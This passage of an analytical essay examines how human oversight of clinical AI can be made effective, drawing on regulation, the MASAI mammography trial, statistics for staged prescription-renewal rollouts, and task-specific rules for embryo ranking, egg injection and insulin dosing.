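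Australia exempts some decision support software from medical device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's rules should therefore cover software that ranks embryos from images. The fertility industry's professional society has run the accreditation scheme for clinics. After embryo mix-ups at Monash IVF became public in 2025, health ministers agreed to move accreditation to an independent national body, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care.

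No rule in any of the four jurisdictions appears to specify whether an embryologist must grade embryos before seeing a program's scores, how many robots one person may supervise, or when a clinic must retest software after changing a camera. An inspector in Britain could raise these matters under general duties of quality and competence, and Article 26 would let EU regulators do something similar from 2028 if the device reform leaves it in place. Elsewhere, clinics mostly decide these matters themselves.

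## How can oversight be arranged so that it works?

Clinics that have to design their own oversight get conflicting advice. Many doctors' groups want a clinician to approve every consequential decision. Some researchers would let software act alone wherever it has passed good tests. Others want people to write the rules and handle exceptions, but no longer approve routine cases.

### Should a clinician approve every consequential decision?

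In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's John Whyte says physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a chatbot to treat them. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This goes further than EU law, because Article 14 requires effective oversight but not approval of each output.

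This position doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate than software. In *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, McDaniels (2026) describes an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis. They say that treating patients also means weighing their circumstances, accepting a risk and taking responsibility for the result, which software can't do however accurate it becomes. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* adds that passing an exam has never been enough to let a person practise medicine independently. Doctors also answer to licensing boards, courts and colleagues. The paper therefore proposes keeping some decisions under human authority whatever AI can do. In Tom's Guide's *AI could transform healthcare for the better*, the emergency physician Imamu Tomlinson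 gives withdrawing care as an example.

Patients seem to want human oversight of AI, at least for some procedures. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI.

The argument from accountability shows that somebody must answer for a treatment, but that person need not approve every step of it, such as each dose from an insulin pump. The argument from circumstances often supports involving the patient more than the doctor. An embryologist who approves a ranking of embryos without knowing how a couple feels about miscarriage has not taken the couple's values into account.

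Approval also protects patients only if the person giving it exercises some judgement. In a June 2026 *Lancet* Viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop review works more as "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", according to the summary posted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They say that clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning AI outputs properly, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer tends to miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. They also say that AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that case-by-case review can't correct.

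The experiments on automation bias support the Viewpoint's claim about clinicians, and the program that selected too few Black patients for extra care fits its claim about scale, but the Viewpoint does not measure how often review is symbolic. Abulibdeh and colleagues want clinicians to treat AI as one input to a discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. More discussion would take time that clinicians already lack. The power to suspend systems seems more useful because it would not add to clinicians' work.

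### Should software act alone where it has passed its tests?

Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and colleagues argue for this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay from August 2026. They say that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, they argue, it also beats people and AI working together, so keeping a human in the loop will make care worse. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI. (Khosla's firm invests in medical AI companies.)

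Some evidence suggests that an AI that outperforms doctors may also outperform doctors working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was.

But in more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The finding therefore applies mainly to that arrangement, and a clinic can choose another. Suppose software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who is free to override it corrects 20 errors but spoils 28 correct outputs, leaving 58 errors. The clinic then lets the reviewer override the software only by citing a fact it didn't have, such as a recent hospital stay. If the reviewer now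 corrects 12 errors and spoils five correct outputs, 43 errors remain, fewer than the software makes alone. These numbers are invented, and a clinic would have to measure its own, but the example shows that better software doesn't automatically make reviewers harmful.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji responds to the essay by arguing that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution. Hospitals have often identified processes associated with good outcomes, such as prescribing the drug a guideline recommends, and then measured those processes. The Kenyan trial showed that process and outcome can diverge. Experts preferred the treatment plans written with AI, but the patients were not clearly better off.

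The essay's position is much more convincing for a narrow task with a checkable answer, such as screening for diabetic eye disease, than for managing chronic illness. A company can test an eye-screening program on 900 patients and publish its error rate, but managing diabetes for ten years involves hundreds of connected decisions, and no single trial can test them all.

The case is also stronger where patients have no doctor to see. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who are critical of unchecked AI, write that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that requiring a human to be constantly available is unrealistic and may add risk. Rajiva Gupta, in the Hindustan Times, warns India against giving AI-only care to people who can't afford a doctor. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, has a similar worry about Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low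 incomes, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Both are right that a second tier of care could become permanent, but when a patient would otherwise go without medicine, it is fair to compare AI care with no care at all.

### Should people set the rules and handle the exceptions?

In an arrangement sometimes called "human in command", people decide what the software may do and change the rules when results are poor. The software handles clear cases and passes the rest to people. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, argues for this arrangement in health insurance, where a large insurer's software may produce thousands of recommendations a day and its reviewers approve them in batches. Knight says that signing off on recommendations this way isn't making a decision.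 The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a company with an interest in insurers' software, but its point about volume is good.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price II distinguishes central governance, such as FDA review, from checks by the hospital and from the judgement of the clinician in the room. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that Price thinks the current system relies too much on the clinician. A hospital can compare a program's errors across thousands of patients, while a clinician usually sees one case at a time and may never learn the outcome.

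With UpDoc, a clinician sets the limits for insulin in advance. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a similar arrangement for prostate scans. The software rules out disease only through a deliberately cautious pathway and sends uncertain scans to a radiologist. Staff must also escalate a scan, and record why, if the image is poor or the result looks inconsistent with it.

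When people review only the cases flagged as exceptions, they don't see errors in the rest. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares the person supervising an AI agent to a school principal who doesn't know there is a problem until a student turns up at the office. If a program confidently misreads a scan, the scan may never reach a radiologist. A clinic that relies on flagging therefore needs to check some ordinary cases too.

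Oversight also has to continue after the system is launched. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system afterwards. The title overstates this finding, because a hospital may have had formal oversight without reporting it, though it would be odd for all 12 studies to leave it out.

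### What a reviewer needs, and how to test for it

A clinic that uses a human reviewer can check whether that person is in a position to catch errors. In a commentary in npj Digital Medicine, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that institutions should specify who reviews, when, with what information, and how they record the review.

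Those requirements are sensible, but a clinic could claim to meet all of them without changing anything. For each condition, the table gives a test that an inspector could carry out. It includes two conditions that these lists don't state separately: information that doesn't come from the software, and freedom from punishment for disagreeing.

| What the reviewer needs | An observable test |
|---|---|
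| Authority | Take the last 20 overrides. How many took effect without a manager's permission? |
| Time | Compare the usual time from opening a case to approving it with the time the same person needs to assess a case unaided |
| Independent information | Check how often the record holds the reviewer's own answer from before they saw the software's, or shows that they opened the original images or notes |
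| Competence | Plant known errors among real cases. Count how many the reviewer catches, and how many correct outputs they reject |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Compare the clicks and paperwork for approving and rejecting. Then compare how managers treated staff after bad outcomes of each kind |

It is hard to judge oversight from the override rate alone. If reviewers never override a program, the program may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking its output. Planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them can help distinguish the two. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a clinic, the system would have to withdraw each planted case before it could affect a patient.

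Planting errors is harder with embryos, because nobody knows which embryo should have come first. But a laboratory could plant a video from another patient or an image badly out of focus. If an embryologist caught 32 of 40 such errors, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 91%. This would test whether embryologists look at the images, though not whether they can spot a subtly wrong ranking. It might also keep them alert, since errors would no longer be so rare. The laboratory should also watch for staff becoming too suspicious and rejecting good recommendations.

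How long a review should take also depends on what the reviewer is checking. In the Illingworth trial's side study, embryologists took 208 seconds to choose an embryo by eye. A reviewer who approves a ranking in ten seconds can't be grading the embryos again, but ten seconds may be enough to confirm that the images are sharp and belong to the right patient. The clinic has to decide which of these checks it is relying on and tell patients which one it is.

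*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests one more condition, that clinicians can work safely when the system is unavailable. A clinic can test this by switching the software off for one day each month and comparing the results with those from other days. This would also keep staff in practice. *Beyond Automation* makes the general point that organisations have to supply these conditions. Embryologists can't give themselves more time or authority by being conscientious.

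### MASAI: one reader or two

The best evidence that a health service can safely reallocate radiologists' attention comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), software gave each mammogram a risk score and supported radiologists in detecting cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, low- and intermediate-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so a person still read every mammogram.

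*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. That means roughly 1,100 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44.2% measured in the trial.

MASAI randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sánchez gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women.

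| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. A weaker check would be expected to miss more of these cancers, so they were the trial's main outcome. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the interval had to stay below 1.20, which it narrowly did. The trial therefore showed that the new arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

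The gain in sensitivity is real, but most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have surfaced before the next screen. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) gives 80.5%. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Yet screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, while there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers.

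Some of those cancers would have grown, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating those would have been unnecessary. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a bigger worry.

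When the software scored a cancer as low-risk, only one radiologist read the mammogram, with help from the same software that had underrated the cancer. The eye-tracking study described earlier suggests that readers do badly on these cases. They may have done badly in MASAI too, but any cancers missed as a result were too few to raise the overall rate of interval cancers above the margin. The trial also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the detection support. Because it had no group in which software read the mammograms alone, it doesn't settle the argument between Emanuel and the AMA.

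Screening programmes can also use the score to select mammograms for extra review. In another study described in *AI software as a third reader*, Dembrower and colleagues kept both radiologists, hid the AI's results from them, and sent any mammogram above a set risk score to a meeting of readers, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' independence but saves none of their reading time, so MASAI's design is more attractive where radiologists are scarce.

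### How many clean reviews are enough?

Health services can also loosen human control in stages, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. The evidence from each stage can be weaker than it looks.

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so the reviews rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases. At that rate, 120 of every 10,000 renewals would be wrong.

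Even this estimate assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they catch only 40%, they could find no errors in 250 reviews even with a true error rate of about 3%. The estimate also treats all drugs alike. If the 250 reviews were spread evenly over nine classes of drug, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors in one class would be compatible with an error rate of about 10% there.

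If a serious error happens once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that 250 reviews would not include one. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 3,000 reviews with no serious errors, or about 4,750 if one turned up. At five minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take 250 hours of a doctor's time, which a company hoping to renew prescriptions across a whole state could afford. A regulator could set an acceptable error rate for each group of drugs and require enough reviews to test it before allowing the next stage.

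Later stages usually rely on samples. At the rates in Utah's early results, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. If 3% of those were doubtful, a doctor who checked a random 10% would review 72 renewals and see, on average, about two of the 22 doubtful ones, leaving about 20 unchecked. The sample would have about a one in ten chance of containing no doubtful renewals, or about one in three if the doctor checked only 5%.

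Sampling therefore does little for the individual patient. It is meant to show whether the error rate is rising, and a small sample is not very good at that either. Two doubtful cases in 72 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 10%. If the rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the doctor would see about four doubtful cases a month instead of two, but even at the old rate, four or more would occur by chance in about one month in six.

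A sample can be more useful if doctors choose part of it by risk, as MASAI did with its second readers. Suppose that blood thinners and a few other risky drugs account for 108 of the 720 renewals and 11 of the 22 doubtful ones. By reviewing all 108, doctors would do 50% more work than with the random sample but find about five times as many doubtful renewals. They should still check some of the other renewals at random, because a list of risky drugs can only cover risks that somebody has thought of.

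### Which decisions need a person?

The disagreement over approval is easier to resolve if we consider one task at a time. Four features of a task seem to matter most.

Software can act first and people can correct it afterward if mistakes soon become obvious and are easy to undo. If a mistake would be permanent, any human check has to come before the action. If there are only seconds to step in, a supervisor will often be too late, so the protection has to be built into the machine's design and limits. If a person can't tell a good output from a bad one, their approval adds little, and the clinic should put the effort into testing instead. If the answer depends on what the patient wants, somebody has to ask the patient, however good the software is.

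| Task | Can a mistake be undone? | Time to step in | Can a person check it? | Does it depend on the patient's values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking embryos | Mostly, if the clinic freezes the others | Minutes to days | Bad images are easy to spot, a bad ranking is not | Sometimes |
| Discarding embryos | No | About a day for fresh embryos, often years for frozen ones | Poorly | Very much |
| Injecting eggs (ICSI) | No | Seconds | Yes, but often too late | Hardly |
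| Adjusting insulin | Partly, by eating sugar or stopping the flow | Minutes to hours | Yes, from glucose readings | A little, in choosing targets |
| Renewing prescriptions | The patient can stop the drug, but the harm may last | Usually days | Only with information beyond the patient's answers | Sometimes |

For ranking embryos, the MASAI approach suggests that an embryologist should grade first and that a second embryologist should look whenever the software's first choice differs. In the Illingworth trial, the choices differed for about a third of patients. At a clinic with 500 patients a year, that would mean about 170 second opinions, which would take about ten hours in total at 208 seconds each. The benefit would probably be small, since a panel of experts picked the successful embryo only slightly more often than the average embryologist did. But a check that doesn't depend on the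 software is worth ten hours a year. If a later trial showed that a program was at least as good as embryologists, a clinic could reasonably let the program rank embryos alone, as long as the clinic first asked couples about their preferences and somebody still checked the images.

Decisions to discard an embryo need a different rule, even if the same program produces the score. A clinic should be able to use the score to keep an embryo it would otherwise discard, but should never discard one because of its score. Clinics in the Illingworth trial used the software this way when deciding which embryos to freeze. The patient should make the final choice, because she will pay for storage and bear the loss. When in doubt, the clinic can freeze the embryo and leave the decision for later.

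Approving each step of an egg injection gives a person little real control once the needle is moving. Approval is most useful at the last point where waiting does no harm, after the robot has chosen a sperm and lined up the egg but before the needle touches it. The clinic can also limit how many eggs a fault can destroy. If a patient has ten eggs, the robot could inject two and stop while the embryologist checks that they are intact. A fault that ruptured half of all eggs would show up in the first two 75% of the time, with eight eggs still untouched. Until there are much larger trials, each robot also needs its own supervisor who still injects eggs by hand often enough to be able to take over.

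Insulin dosing is the best candidate for letting software act alone, because feedback is quick and trials support it, although a large overdose can be fatal. The doctor's time is better spent on the settings and on patterns in the records, such as low glucose at 3 a.m. every night, than on individual doses.

Prescription renewals need different rules for different drugs. For a drug whose risks hardly change from year to year, software could issue the renewal and doctors could check a sample. A contraceptive pill containing oestrogen should require a recent blood pressure reading, which would do more good than a doctor's signature on the patient's answers. A doctor should continue to approve blood thinners, with the relevant blood test results on the screen.

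The doctor who first prescribed a drug is the person most likely to know why it has become unsuitable. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Doctronic limits how many times in a row a patient can renew, so that patients see a doctor periodically, and that it sends its renewals to the Surescripts network. But it doesn't alert the original prescriber, and leaves patients to tell that doctor about the renewal. An automatic message to the prescriber, with a day or two to object before the pharmacy fills the prescription, would cost very little. Patients who had already run out could get a few days' supply while they waited.
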